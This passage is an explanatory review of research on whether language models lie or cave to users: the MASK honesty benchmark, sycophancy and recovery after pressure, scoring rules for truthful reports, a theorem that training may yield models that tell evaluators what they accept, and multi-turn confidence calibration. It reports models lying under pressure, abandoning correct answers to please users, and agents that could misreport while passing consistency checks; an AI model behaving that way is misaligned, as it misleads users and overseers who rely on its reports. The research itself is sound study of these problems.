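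The main honesty score is the share of cases without a lie, which inflates the scores of models that have few beliefs to contradict. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied in only 13.1% of cases, half as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it was explicitly honest in only 13.9%. In the other 73%, it either evaded the question or had no consistent belief. When Ren and colleagues excluded the cases without a belief, the link between computation and lying weakened but didn't disappear.

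They also checked their labels by asking GPT-4o afterwards, in a way meant to release it from its role, whether its pressured statement had been true. Its replies agreed with the labels 83.6% of the time. If GPT-4o had simply backed down whenever it was questioned, it would have said that every statement was false and agreed with the labels only about 67% of the time, because it had given about twice as many lies as honest replies. GPT-4o could therefore distinguish its lies from its honest replies to some extent, which supports the labels.

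### Current use and criticism

Developers and researchers still use MASK. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives honesty scores of around 45% for its own model and most of the comparison models, and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It replaces the word "belief" with "knowledge", although the procedure can also pick out false answers. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 20.8% to 38.0% by adjusting its activations. They describe the neutral question as probing the model's "internal representation of truth", but a question and answer can't show how the model represents anything.

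A high honesty score on MASK may not predict much about deception elsewhere. In an exploratory analysis, *Lies We Can See* (2026) compares the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won a game as the impostor, a role that requires deceiving the other players. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had high honesty scores but won about as often as the average model.

Other tests for lying assign beliefs in similar ways. *Did you lie?* (2026) uses only trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and takes the correct answer as evidence of belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) requires five agreeing answers and calls the result a "default belief", which is what the usual assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. That name is more accurate than "belief" because it leaves open what the model believes while playing another character. Both tests use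 only true answers, so neither measures a model's false beliefs.

The main criticism of MASK is that a model's pressured answer may be fiction rather than a lie. In one prompt, the model is a secret service agent who knows about a security breach under the White House, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also described itself snapping to attention and holding his gaze. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that it was writing fiction. They also asked Google's models whether system prompts were likely to come up in real use. The larger, newer models judged most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than a set of real ones, though the question itself may have made them more likely to doubt the prompts.

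Smith and colleagues also describe a more general problem. Questioning a model within a conversation often shows what it believes there, if its answers stay the same when the questions are reworded. But a model that is keeping up a lie will answer those questions falsely too, so they have to be asked in another conversation, where the model's beliefs may differ.

### Asking again after the model has given way

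One response to this problem is to withdraw the pressure within the same conversation. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) tested this on seven open models, most of them small and all several generations old. A simulated user argued for a particular wrong answer over several turns, then told the model to ignore the arguments and answer factually. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, Mistral 7B gave the wrong answer an average probability of 9% before the pressure, 92% under it, and 75% after the instruction to ignore it.

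Shnaidman counted a model as recovered on a set of questions only if its accuracy and probabilities were almost the same as without any pressure. Telling the model to ignore the pressure achieved this in 2 of 14 combinations of model and question set. Having the user admit to being wrong also worked in 2, and asking the model to check its answer worked in 3. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary worked in 11, and deleting it worked in all 14. Deletion was almost guaranteed to work because it removes the pressure from the model's input. But the failures show that telling a model to ignore earlier pressure is much less reliable than starting a new conversation.

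*Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) studies what happens after a model accepts a false answer. Its method, Knowledge Answer Divergence, starts with two wordings of a factual question and continues only if the model answers both correctly, which makes it less likely that the first answer was a lucky guess. A simulated user then contradicts the model, asserts a particular false answer, insists on it and finally appeals to an authority. As soon as the model explicitly adopts the false answer, the researchers save the conversation and continue several copies of it separately, so they can compare what the model says next under different conditions.

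In the most carefully controlled comparison, each copy ended with the original question and the instruction "Answer now from your own knowledge, disregarding any prior claims." Only the earlier conversation differed. The table shows the results for 46 cases in which Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, had changed its answer under pressure.

| Conversation before the final question | Right answers out of 46 |
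|---|---|
| Everything, including the pressure and the false answer | 16 |
| The original question and the model's correct answer | 32 |
| The original question and a neutral acknowledgement | 42 |
| Nothing (fresh context) | 41 |

Llama could still produce the right answer in most of these cases, but usually not while the argument was in its input. The difference between 16 and 42 is far too large to be chance. The model also did worse after seeing its own correct answer than after a neutral acknowledgement. The reason for this is less clear, and the gap between 32 and 41 could be chance. The count of 16 isn't very stable, since an earlier run with different technical settings gave 7.

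When a model failed to return to the right answer, it usually no longer endorsed the false one. In an earlier run with five models, the 126 replies given with the full conversation included 68 right answers, 20 endorsements of the false answer, 36 hedges or refusals to answer, and 2 other answers. Counting only right answers would group the hedges with the endorsements, although only the endorsements suggest that the model had come to believe the false claim.

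For the Qwen and DeepSeek models in the controlled comparison, removing the earlier pressure from the context made no clear difference to how often they answered correctly when asked again. In the main experiment, Qwen 3.5 4B gave in to pressure on 199 questions. When Dutta and colleagues asked again in the same conversation, it answered 185 of them correctly, compared with 194 in a fresh one. A DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters gave in on 62 questions. It answered all of them correctly in the same conversation and 54 in a fresh one, though some of the eight failures were right answers in the wrong format. Six larger models, accessed through online services, gave 79 right answers out of 87 in the same conversation and 75 in a fresh one. The wording of the two questions differed, so small differences between the results mean little.

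These models dropped the false answer almost as soon as someone asked the question again. That is hard to explain if they had come to believe it, but consistent with their having conceded for a single turn. Dutta and colleagues classified the models' written replies, while Shnaidman measured the probability of each possible answer. A model can return to the right answer and still give the wrong one more probability than it did before the argument.

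Dutta and colleagues then used replies from fresh contexts to choose the final answer. Whenever a model reversed its answer, their program asked it the question in two wordings, in fresh contexts. If the two replies agreed, the program gave the user that answer. Otherwise it gave none. For two of the small models together, this reduced the remaining false answers from 2 in 200 to none. But in 200 other cases, where the user's correction had been right, it reduced the number of right final answers from 163 to none.

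This would happen in transcript D as well. A fresh context removes the user's argument along with any pressure, so the model would probably go back to 40. A fresh context also can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time someone asks. It shows the model's answer without the conversation. That answer is the model's belief in the conversation only if nothing there gave the model a reason to change its belief.

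### Opinions without an answer key

Nobody can say which answer in transcript C is correct, so there is no error to recover from. MASK excludes opinions for this reason. A model asked directly for its opinion may also reply only that, as an AI, it has none. A multiple-choice survey avoids this by making the model choose, but then it records a preference even if the model has none.

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of finding out a model's opinion. The study tested 13 models in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 claims, including some about abortion, free will, the Brazilian economy and settled science. Another model played a user who agreed with the claim, disagreed with it or was undecided. In the direct version, the user asked for the model's opinion and became more insistent over five turns. In the indirect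 version, the user argued about the claim for five turns without ever asking for an opinion, and a judge model inferred the tested model's position from its final reply.

A model that supports a claim whichever user it is talking to has at least a stable position. Nogueira and colleagues call a model sycophantic on a claim if it supports the claim with a user who agrees and rejects it with a user who disagrees. The median model was sycophantic on 50% of claims in the direct version and 79% in the indirect one. Llama 4 Maverick's rate rose from 34% to 95%. Claude Opus 4.6's rate also rose, from 24% to 37%, but it took a stable position on 55% of claims in both versions. Kimi K2 was slightly less sycophantic in the indirect version, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below 8% in both.

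GPT-5.4 agreed with both users on 55% of claims in the direct version and never opposed both. Chance alone can't explain that difference, because a model that ignored the user's opinion would be just as likely to oppose both users as to agree with both. Some of the pattern could still be due to chance, since each figure comes from one conversation per claim and type of user.

The indirect version still puts pressure on the model through five turns of increasingly forceful argument, and some of those arguments may be good evidence. The judge also had to decide whether a model had conceded, and someone can admit that an opponent has made a strong case without adopting the opponent's view. The results show that many models abandon their stated opinions during a debate, but they don't show that the models had no opinions beforehand.

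A gentler indirect test would use ordinary tasks in fresh contexts. A researcher studying transcript C could ask the model to rank ten proposals for raising turnout, including compulsory voting, or to advise a new country on its election law. If the model usually favored compulsory voting across many samples and different tasks, it would have a leaning that no user had suggested. If the results varied with the wording of the task, "no belief" would describe the model better than either reply in the transcript.

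### The comparison with Asch's experiments

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch had a participant and several accomplices say aloud which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. When the accomplices all named the same wrong line, participants went along with them about a third of the time, although people judging alone almost never made a mistake. In one variation, participants heard the group but wrote their answers privately, and they conformed much less. This suggests that many of those who conformed aloud hadn't changed their minds.

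Asking a model again in a fresh context differs from having the participants write their answers down. The participants had still heard the group, so if it had convinced them, they would have written down the wrong line. A model in a fresh context has no record of the user's objection, so it would answer Canberra again whether the user had convinced it or it had agreed only to be polite.

The questions Dutta and colleagues asked with the full conversation included are a closer parallel to Asch's experiment, because the model still has the pressure in its input when it answers. Most of the models they tested then returned to the right answer, as Asch's participants tended to do when they wrote their answers down. Llama usually didn't, but it may have been continuing to defer, since the user who had pressed it was still asking the questions.

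A researcher could tell the model that the user won't see its next answer, but that assurance would just be more text in the prompt, and the model might not treat it as true. Writing the answer down spared people the embarrassment of contradicting a roomful of others. It is unclear what privacy would change for a model, which may agree with users because training rewarded agreement and could keep doing so in an answer that no user will read.

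## Incentives for reporting a belief truthfully

A language model that agrees with users because training rewarded agreement is like a forecaster who gains by reporting a probability different from the one they believe. Economists and statisticians have studied this problem for decades. What someone reports depends on their credence, or how likely they think a claim is, and on what they stand to gain from the report, so others can infer the credence only if they know the reward. Belief elicitation is the design of rewards under which people do best by reporting what they believe. The theory doesn't settle whether a model has beliefs, but it shows how far a given reward can move a report away from the credence.

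### Scoring rules that reward the truth

Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues (2023), in *Elicitability*, trace this work from Brier in 1950 to Savage in 1971. Brier scored forecasts by their squared distance from the outcome. In one version of his rule, a forecaster who reports probability *x* for a claim earns 1 − (1 − *x*)² if the claim is true and 1 − *x*² if it is false. If the forecaster's credence is 0.7, the expected score is

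0.7 × [1 − (1 − *x*)²] + 0.3 × [1 − *x*²] = 0.79 − (*x* − 0.7)².

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in a claim, and its report is scored as 1 minus the squared difference between the report and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false). By the model's own credence, reporting 0.7 scores 0.79 on average, reporting 0.5 scores 0.75, and reporting 1.0 scores 0.70. The average is highest when the report equals the credence, and the same holds for any other credence. Rules with this property are called proper scoring rules.

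Some scoring rules that look reasonable don't reward truthful reporting. If a forecaster who reports probability *x* earns *x* when the claim is true and 1 − *x* when it is false, the expected score at a credence of 0.7 is 0.3 + 0.4*x*, which is highest at *x* = 1. Anyone with a credence above 0.5 therefore maximizes their expected score by claiming to be certain. Marking answers only as right or wrong has a similar effect, because admitting doubt earns nothing. A model trained on such marks could give an unhedged first answer even when its credence is moderate.

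### A reward for siding with the user

Now suppose that a user has denied the claim, and that the forecaster also earns *b*(1 − *x*) for siding with the user, where *b* is the value of the user's approval. The expected total is

0.79 − (*x* − 0.7)² + *b*(1 − *x*).

The slope of this expression is −2(*x* − 0.7) − *b*, which is zero at *x* = 0.7 − *b*/2. If the bonus *b* is 0.4, the best report is 0.5, even though the forecaster's credence is still 0.7. Reporting 0.5 earns 0.75 + 0.20 = 0.95, while the truthful report earns 0.79 + 0.12 = 0.91. A bonus of 1 would move the best report to 0.2, on the opposite side of 0.5 from the forecaster's credence.

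This is a simple model of how approval can produce a hedge. The first report carries no bonus because the user hasn't yet taken a side. In a chat model, *b* would represent the weight preference training has given to agreement. Someone who sees only the second report can't infer the credence without knowing *b*. A report of 0.5 fits a credence of 0.5 with no bonus, 0.7 with a bonus of 0.4, or 0.9 with a bonus of 0.8.

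A bonus for agreeing with the user can change a model's yes-or-no answer even if its credence stays the same. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and agreeing with the user adds *b* in either case. If the model has a credence of 0.7 in its first answer and the user disagrees, keeping the answer scores 0.7 on average and switching scores 0.3 + *b*, so switching scores higher when *b* is above 0.4. At a credence of 0.99, *b* would have to be above 0.98. This fits Huang and Zhang's finding that disagreement had the most effect on stories where a model's own verdicts were divided. The finding doesn't show that a bonus for agreement was the cause, since a real loss of credence would also change weakly held answers first.

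One remedy is to remove the bonus, as MASK does by asking a neutral question separately. Another is to increase the reward for accuracy. Azrieli and colleagues study an analyst who gains by misreporting, and they note that if a payment rule already rewards truthful reports most, multiplying the payments can make the incentive arbitrarily strong. If the forecaster's accuracy score counts ten times as much, the best report with *b* = 0.4 is 0.68, much closer to the credence.

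### What people do when they know the rule

Under Brier's rule, the expected score is nearly flat around the truthful report. Being off by 0.1 lowers it by only 0.01, so a small reason to misreport can move the report a long way. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether people tell the truth under a rule of this shape. They told students the chance that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them to report that chance, so the experimenters knew what a truthful report would be.

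The score set the chance of winning $8. This should stop cautious people from reporting numbers closer to 50% to even out their winnings, a known problem when scores are paid in cash. With a single prize, even a cautious person does best by maximising the chance of winning it.

Students who could see the chances of winning for each possible report gave a false report 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for students told only that the truth would pay best. When the announced chance was not 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%. More than half of the first group's false reports in those cases lay between the announced chance and 50%.

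The payoffs may explain why. If the chance of red is 80%, a student who truthfully reports 80% wins the prize 96% of the time when the urn is red and 36% of the time when it is blue. Reporting 70% changes those figures to 91% and 51%. This lowers the overall chance of winning only from 84% to 83%, and it protects the student much better if the urn is blue. One student explained that reporting 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was.

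Confusion about the task can't account for this, since students without the payoff details reported accurately much more often. In another group that learned the payoffs gradually from feedback, false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), an earlier version of the work, reported that only 15% of participants were consistently truthful with full information. *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022) found that explaining the incentives also increased false reports under a different payment method. A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports.

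A proper scoring rule guarantees honest reports only from someone who cares solely about the expected score and can work out how to maximise it. A person who reports 50% may be giving a safe answer rather than expressing doubt, and the same may be true of a model's hedged answer.

### Claims that nobody can check

Brier's rule also requires someone to find out whether the claim was true, though a partial check is sometimes enough. In an example from Azrieli and colleagues, a drug company knows more than a regulator about how often a drug works, and the regulator can test the drug on one patient. One result can't establish the success rate, but if the company's payment falls with the squared distance between its estimate and the result, the company still does best by reporting its true average estimate. With two patients, the regulator can also get the company to reveal how uncertain it is.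 No finite number of patients is enough to elicit the company's median estimate or the rate it thinks most likely.

Opinions such as the one in transcript C can't be scored against a later result. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposes asking each respondent for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. Suppose 40% of respondents favour compulsory voting and the typical prediction was 30%. Those in favour score log(0.40/0.30), or about 0.29, and those against score log(0.60/0.70), or about −0.15, although they are the majority.

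Respondents gain by answering honestly because they treat their own opinion as a sample of what others think. Someone who favours compulsory voting will normally expect more support for it than an opponent would, and so will expect the group as a whole to underestimate that support. The argument assumes that respondents would agree about how common each opinion is if they set their own aside. The original version also needs a very large number of respondents.

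Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, developed a related method called peer prediction, which scores one person's report by how well it predicts another's. Suppose two people review a restaurant, and the chance that one has a good meal is 0.8 if the other does and 0.4 if the other doesn't. The organiser treats a review of "good" as a forecast of 0.8 that the other review will be good, and "bad" as a forecast of 0.4, then uses Brier's rule to score the forecast against the other review. If the other reviewer is honest, someone who had a good meal expects a score of 0.84 for saying so and 0.68 for lying.

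But if both write "good" whatever they ate, each scores 0.96. Two copies of a chat model that are both given the user's opinion could likewise score well by repeating it. The method would reward that agreement as readily as it rewards honesty, so researchers would at least have to keep the user's opinion out of the copies' prompts. Copies of one model also share their training, so they may agree because they make the same mistakes.

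### Beliefs revealed by decisions

We can look at what someone does instead of asking them for a number. Ramsey (1931) argued in *Truth and probability* that we can measure a degree of belief by the odds at which a person will bet. Someone who will pay at most 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if a claim is true has a credence of about 0.7 in that claim.

According to *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley, 2004), Ramsey was looking for a notion of partial belief as a cause of action, and felt that it would be indefinite without a way to measure it. In a 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he dropped this psychological reading and treated probability as a condition of consistency on people who act to maximise expected utility. On the later reading, a language model whose choices are consistent enough could have credences even if nothing inside it corresponds to them.

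In the theory of subjective probability that Savage and others developed, the probability that a person's choices reveal must not depend on the prize. This gives a test for hedges. Suppose the model in transcript A has said that it isn't sure about tungsten, and the user asks whether to write it on a form or leave the space blank. A blank loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 10. Writing "tungsten" is the better choice only if the credence in it is above 0.9. If the model recommends writing it, then the model understated the credence it acts on when it hedged.

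We can infer a credence from a bet only if we know the bettor's preferences, which are hard to establish for a model. The reluctance to bet that Smolin and Wilder found in weaker models, for instance, could come from risk aversion rather than incoherence. Of two other studies from 2026 that address this problem, one assumes nothing about the model's preferences and the other tells the model the loss assigned to each outcome.

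Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, gave four models 200 cases in each of four medical tasks. In one context they asked for the probability that the patient had the condition, and in another they asked the model to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They then applied two tests that any roughly rational decision-maker should pass, whatever its preferences.

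The first test is whether the stated probability reflects everything the model knows about the patient's condition. Suppose a model states 30% for a large group of patients but diagnoses only some of them. If 40% of those it diagnosed are ill and 25% of the others are, its decisions drew on information missing from the stated probability. The second test is whether, as the stated probability rises, the model's choices shift consistently towards the actions that suit an ill patient.

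All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, though often by a small margin. Using the action as well as the stated probability to predict the patient's condition reduced the error by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout. A model could fail this test without misreporting, for instance if it rounded its probabilities. On the second test, nine of the 16 combinations showed a clear shift in the right direction. Another six were consistent with a weaker version that allows choices to stay the same as the probability rises, and Llama on the fever task failed even the weaker version.

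Passing both tests would still not prove sincerity. Yamin and colleagues say that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could misreport deliberately and pass.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested models on cases with a known correct probability. Each model saw a table of past cases and judged a new one. One prompt asked for a probability and described Brier's rule. Nine others asked for a yes-or-no decision and stated the penalty for each kind of mistake. The penalties made "yes" the better choice above a probability of 0.1 in one prompt, 0.2 in the next, and so on up to 0.9. If a model says yes up to 0.6 and no from 0.7, its decisions imply a credence between 0.6 and 0.7, but decisions that switch back and forth don't imply a single credence.

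The table gives results for the hardest cases, which had five features. The last two columns split the avoidable loss from a model's decisions into the part caused by errors in its stated probability and the part caused by decisions that didn't fit that probability. Both are given as shares of the largest possible loss.

| Model and reasoning setting | Decisions with a single switch point | Cost from the stated probability | Cost from decisions that didn't fit it |
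|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium | 100% | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 95.5% | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5.5, none | 84.1% | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Llama 4 Scout, thinking | 56.3% | 0.039 | 0.010 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, none | 44.5% | 0.031 | 0.061 |

GPT-5.5 stated about equally good probabilities with and without reasoning, but its decisions fit those probabilities much less well without reasoning. Even when Sun and colleagues gave it the probability, it chose the matching action only 87% to 90% of the time. A model's actions can therefore fail to match its stated probabilities because it has difficulty using a number, so GPT-5.5 may not have been acting on a different belief.

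For strong models that reason before answering, a stated probability is a fairly good guide to the credence they act on. But no user objected to an answer in either study. The approval model suggests that an objection could make a language model's stated probability differ from the credence it acts on, if training rewarded what it says about the disputed claim and not what it recommends.

### Training in place of payment

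This theory assumes a reporter who can gain something, but a language model has no use for money, and a score described in a prompt is only more text. Yamin and colleagues consider it difficult to give a model credible incentives in a simulation. When they told models that squared error would determine their score, the probabilities from GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed no more than when the researchers repeated the question, while Llama's changed more.

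Training rewards serve the same function as payment because they shape the model's reports whether or not the model wants anything. The bonus *b* then describes a tendency the model acquired in training, and the model needn't expect approval from the current user.

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward of 1 − (*x* − *p*)², where *x* is the probability the model states and *p* is the correct probability. On a hail-forecasting task, this reduced the cost due to inaccurate stated probabilities by 0.125, on the same scale as in the table. The total cost of the model's decisions fell by only 0.024 when it made them in a separate conversation, but by 0.111 when it could see the probability it had just stated. Rewarding only the decisions reduced their total cost by 0.184, but reduced the part due to stated probabilities by just 0.020.

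Training can improve what a model reports without much effect on what it does, and vice versa. Similarly, a reward for agreeable answers might change a model's statements without changing much of its other behaviour. So there is less reason to treat a trained statement of confidence as a direct report of the belief behind the model's decisions.

Training also differs from payment because it changes the reporter. Paying a person according to a scoring rule leaves their belief and goals unchanged and makes honesty the best way to pursue those goals. The reward in the hail experiment taught the model to state correct probabilities, which is different from teaching it to report what it already believed. After training, nobody scores the answers, so developers have to hope that the model learned to be honest and not something else that earned the same reward.

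### A limit on training for honesty

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train an AI system to report what it knows, including about matters its developers can't observe. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a broad class of training methods can't guarantee that a system will do this.

In the proof, an agent's answer is honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. An evaluator marks each answer by comparing it with the evaluator's own best guess. An evaluation simulator is an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluator would accept. The theorem has three conditions:

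1. The training reward depends only on whether the answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator is never wrong in the situations used for training, but is wrong in at least one other situation.
3. The training method is indifferent between all agents that behave optimally in training, meaning that for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

If these hold, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

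The proof compares two goals, giving the most probable answer and giving the evaluator's answer. The evaluator is always right in training, so both goals lead to the same answers and the same reward. An agent that pursues the second goal perfectly in every situation therefore behaves optimally in training, and by the third condition the method may produce it. In the situation where the evaluator is wrong, this agent gives the evaluator's answer although it considers another more probable. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is correct, the model may have learned to predict what the engineer would say instead of whether the code is correct, and the two differ only when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to notice.

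The proof also assumes that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, that questions about those variables are unambiguous, and that the agent makes no mistakes about what it observes. Real systems may violate all three, which would probably make the problem harder.

A companion theorem is closer to transcript B. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, then every optimal agent is an evaluation simulator, so dishonesty is certain, not just possible. The theorem also assumes further technical conditions, including that the answer affects nothing except the reward. Human raters make this kind of mistake when they tend to accept an answer because it agrees with a mistaken user. The best-scoring model would then say "Sydney" to a user who had suggested it, even though it considered Canberra more probable.

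The main theorem is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests, because it shows only that training may go wrong, not how likely that is. It also depends heavily on the third condition, since a method that could produce any agent with a perfect score could obviously produce a bad one. Actual training methods probably favour some of these agents, perhaps because they are simpler to learn, but nobody knows whether this favours the honest ones.

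Friedl and colleagues also prove that if an agent is capable enough and its observations determine the answer, its honest answers are exactly the true ones, so correct feedback rewards honesty. The agent may still answer dishonestly outside training. Developers can reduce this risk by training on cases that would fool the evaluator but whose answers the developers already know, such as code in which they planted a bug. They can also break the third condition by choosing between agents based on something other than their answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest using measurements of a model's internal state as feedback, which would help only if those measurements show what the model takes to be true.

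## Measures of confidence before and after a follow-up

A researcher can measure a model's confidence before and after a follow-up to find out whether the follow-up weakened the model's belief or only changed its reply. If the model's confidence in tungsten fell from 0.99 to 0.8 in transcript A, its hedge would reflect a real change. But there are several measures of confidence, and one can rise while another falls after the same follow-up.

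### Three measures

Verbalized confidence is the number or phrase, such as a probability from 0 to 1, that a model gives when asked how confident it is. Researchers can use it with any model, including those whose developers don't reveal the probabilities of individual words.

Sequence likelihood combines the probabilities that the model gave to the words of its answer. For an answer made up of *n* words or pieces of words, the usual formula is

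exp[(1/*n*) × Σ log P(piece | all earlier text)],

which is the geometric mean of the probabilities. If an answer has two pieces with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, its sequence likelihood is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Averaging keeps long answers from scoring low just because they have more pieces. The result still describes one particular wording, so a model could be sure of the capital and score low because it was torn between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra".

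Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in 2022. It measures a model's confidence in a claim, not in the claim's wording. The researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false, and records the probability the model gives to "A". A model that would write "A" every time might still give it a probability of only 0.6.

### Calibration and ranking

Researchers usually judge these measures by how well they match the model's accuracy. Suppose a model answers ten questions. It reports a confidence of 0.9 on five of them and gets four right, and it reports 0.6 on the other five and gets two right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Here it is

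0.5 × |0.9 − 0.8| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.4| = 0.15.

A score of 0 is perfect. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The example has six right answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and the same confidence in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

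A model can do well on one score and badly on the other. If the model had reported 0.6 for all ten answers, its ECE would be 0, because it got six of them right, but its AUROC would be 0.5. If it had instead halved every number it reported, its AUROC would stay the same and its ECE would be much worse.

Both scores also depend on how they are measured. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answers that five open models had given to four sets of questions fixed and computed each answer's likelihood after different introductory text. The average likelihood was 0.15 after the question alone and 0.73 after the original prompt, which had also asked the model to state its confidence. The AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76, so the change affected the ranking of the answers as well as their average likelihood. Verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, which is better than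 likelihood measured after the question alone but worse than likelihood measured after the original prompt.

Every follow-up changes the text before the next answer, so the likelihood of that answer can change even if the model's view of the question doesn't.

### Why a calibrated signal may not be a credence

Calibration compares a signal with how often the answers are right, but a credence can be poorly calibrated. Someone who is 95% sure of each of their answers and gets 70% of them right still has a credence of 0.95 in each one.

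A signal can also be well calibrated without being the model's credence. An observer who knows that a model gets 99% of capital cities right and 60% of obscure dates could attach those numbers to its answers and be perfectly calibrated. The numbers would be the observer's credences, and the model might have none. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that scientists who attribute credences to a model are making a literal claim about it. They consider it plausible that models have credences but find the current evidence inconclusive. Good calibration alone can't establish the literal claim, but it is some evidence, because on questions where we expect a model to know the answers, a signal unrelated to accuracy would be a poor candidate for its credence.

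Work on conversations provides a real example of a calibrated signal that probably isn't a credence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, define ECE@T as the ECE of the answers given at turn T of a conversation. They asked three small open models factual questions and then challenged the answers, for example by claiming that most people would disagree. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, ECE rose between the first and second turns from 6% to 26% for sequence likelihood, from 22% to 42% for verbalized confidence, and from 23% to 32% for P(True). Sequence likelihood was too high at the second turn, and in an average of 24% of the conversations where it rose, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

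Their remedy, MTCal, is a small separate network that takes the model's activations as input and outputs a confidence. They trained it without changing the language model's weights, grouping the answers at each turn by likelihood and using each group's accuracy as the target. MTCal's expected calibration error (ECE) was 5% at the first turn and 2% at the second.

In one example from Zhang, Li and colleagues, the model names Henry IV as the first monarch of the House of Lancaster, and MTCal gives this answer a confidence of 0.65. The user objects, then calls the answer stupid. The model repeats its answer both times, and the confidence rises to 0.69 and then 0.75. When the model switches to Henry of Grosmont, the confidence drops to 0.44. These scores make sense for an observer, because an answer that the model keeps after two challenges is more likely to be right. But an insult gives the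 model no reason to become more confident in its answer. MTCal's output affects what the model does only if it is used to help choose the model's words, as it was in a separate experiment.

Calibration can also be poor when the user provides helpful information. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models one clue at a time about a secret city and asked for a guess after each. They scored the trend in confidence from −1 (always falling) through 0 (no trend) to 1 (always rising). Although each clue narrowed the options, Llama 3.1 8B scored only −0.07 on verbalized confidence and 0.20 on P(True). It scored 0.69 on a new measure, P(Sufficient), which is based on whether the model judges the clues so far to be enough to show that the answer is the only correct one. So the model's outputs did reflect the growing evidence, but the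 usual confidence measures mostly failed to detect it.

### The user's doubt and the user's answer

These studies examine how well a measure tracks accuracy during a conversation. *Not One Belief* (Tran, October 2026) examines which part of a follow-up changes which measure. Tran divides a follow-up into a speech act, such as asking again, agreeing or objecting, and an optional answer string (an answer that the user names). "I think it's Sydney" in transcript B contains the answer string "Sydney", while "Are you sure?" in transcript A has no answer string.

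The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 200 trivia questions. The model always chose the most probable next word. It initially got 119 questions right and 81 wrong. Tran then continued the same conversations with different follow-ups.

| Follow-up | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Right answers broken (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Says the answer is correct | 2 | 8 |
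| Objects without naming another answer | 12 | 71 |
| Names the correct answer | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and names the correct answer | 65 | 15 |
| Names a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and names a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

An objection that named the correct answer broke 15 answers, but most of these were scoring errors because the first answer was already an acceptable form of the correct one.

Tran concludes that whether a model changes its answer depends on which answer the follow-up names, not on the kind of speech act, such as objecting or agreeing. The table supports this for repairs, in which a wrong answer becomes correct. Objecting repaired few wrong answers unless the user also named the right one, and naming the right one worked almost as well without an objection. The same pattern appeared in other models and sets of questions. In every full-size comparison that Tran retained,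 an objection naming the correct answer repaired at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing did.

The conclusion is too strong for right answers. An objection that named no alternative made the model give up 71 of 119 right answers (60%), so objecting alone had a large effect. The table also doesn't show that an objection always adds to the effect of naming an answer. The model gave up 77 right answers when the follow-up only named a wrong answer, but just 30 when it also objected. The wording of the two follow-ups differed in other ways too, which may explain the gap.

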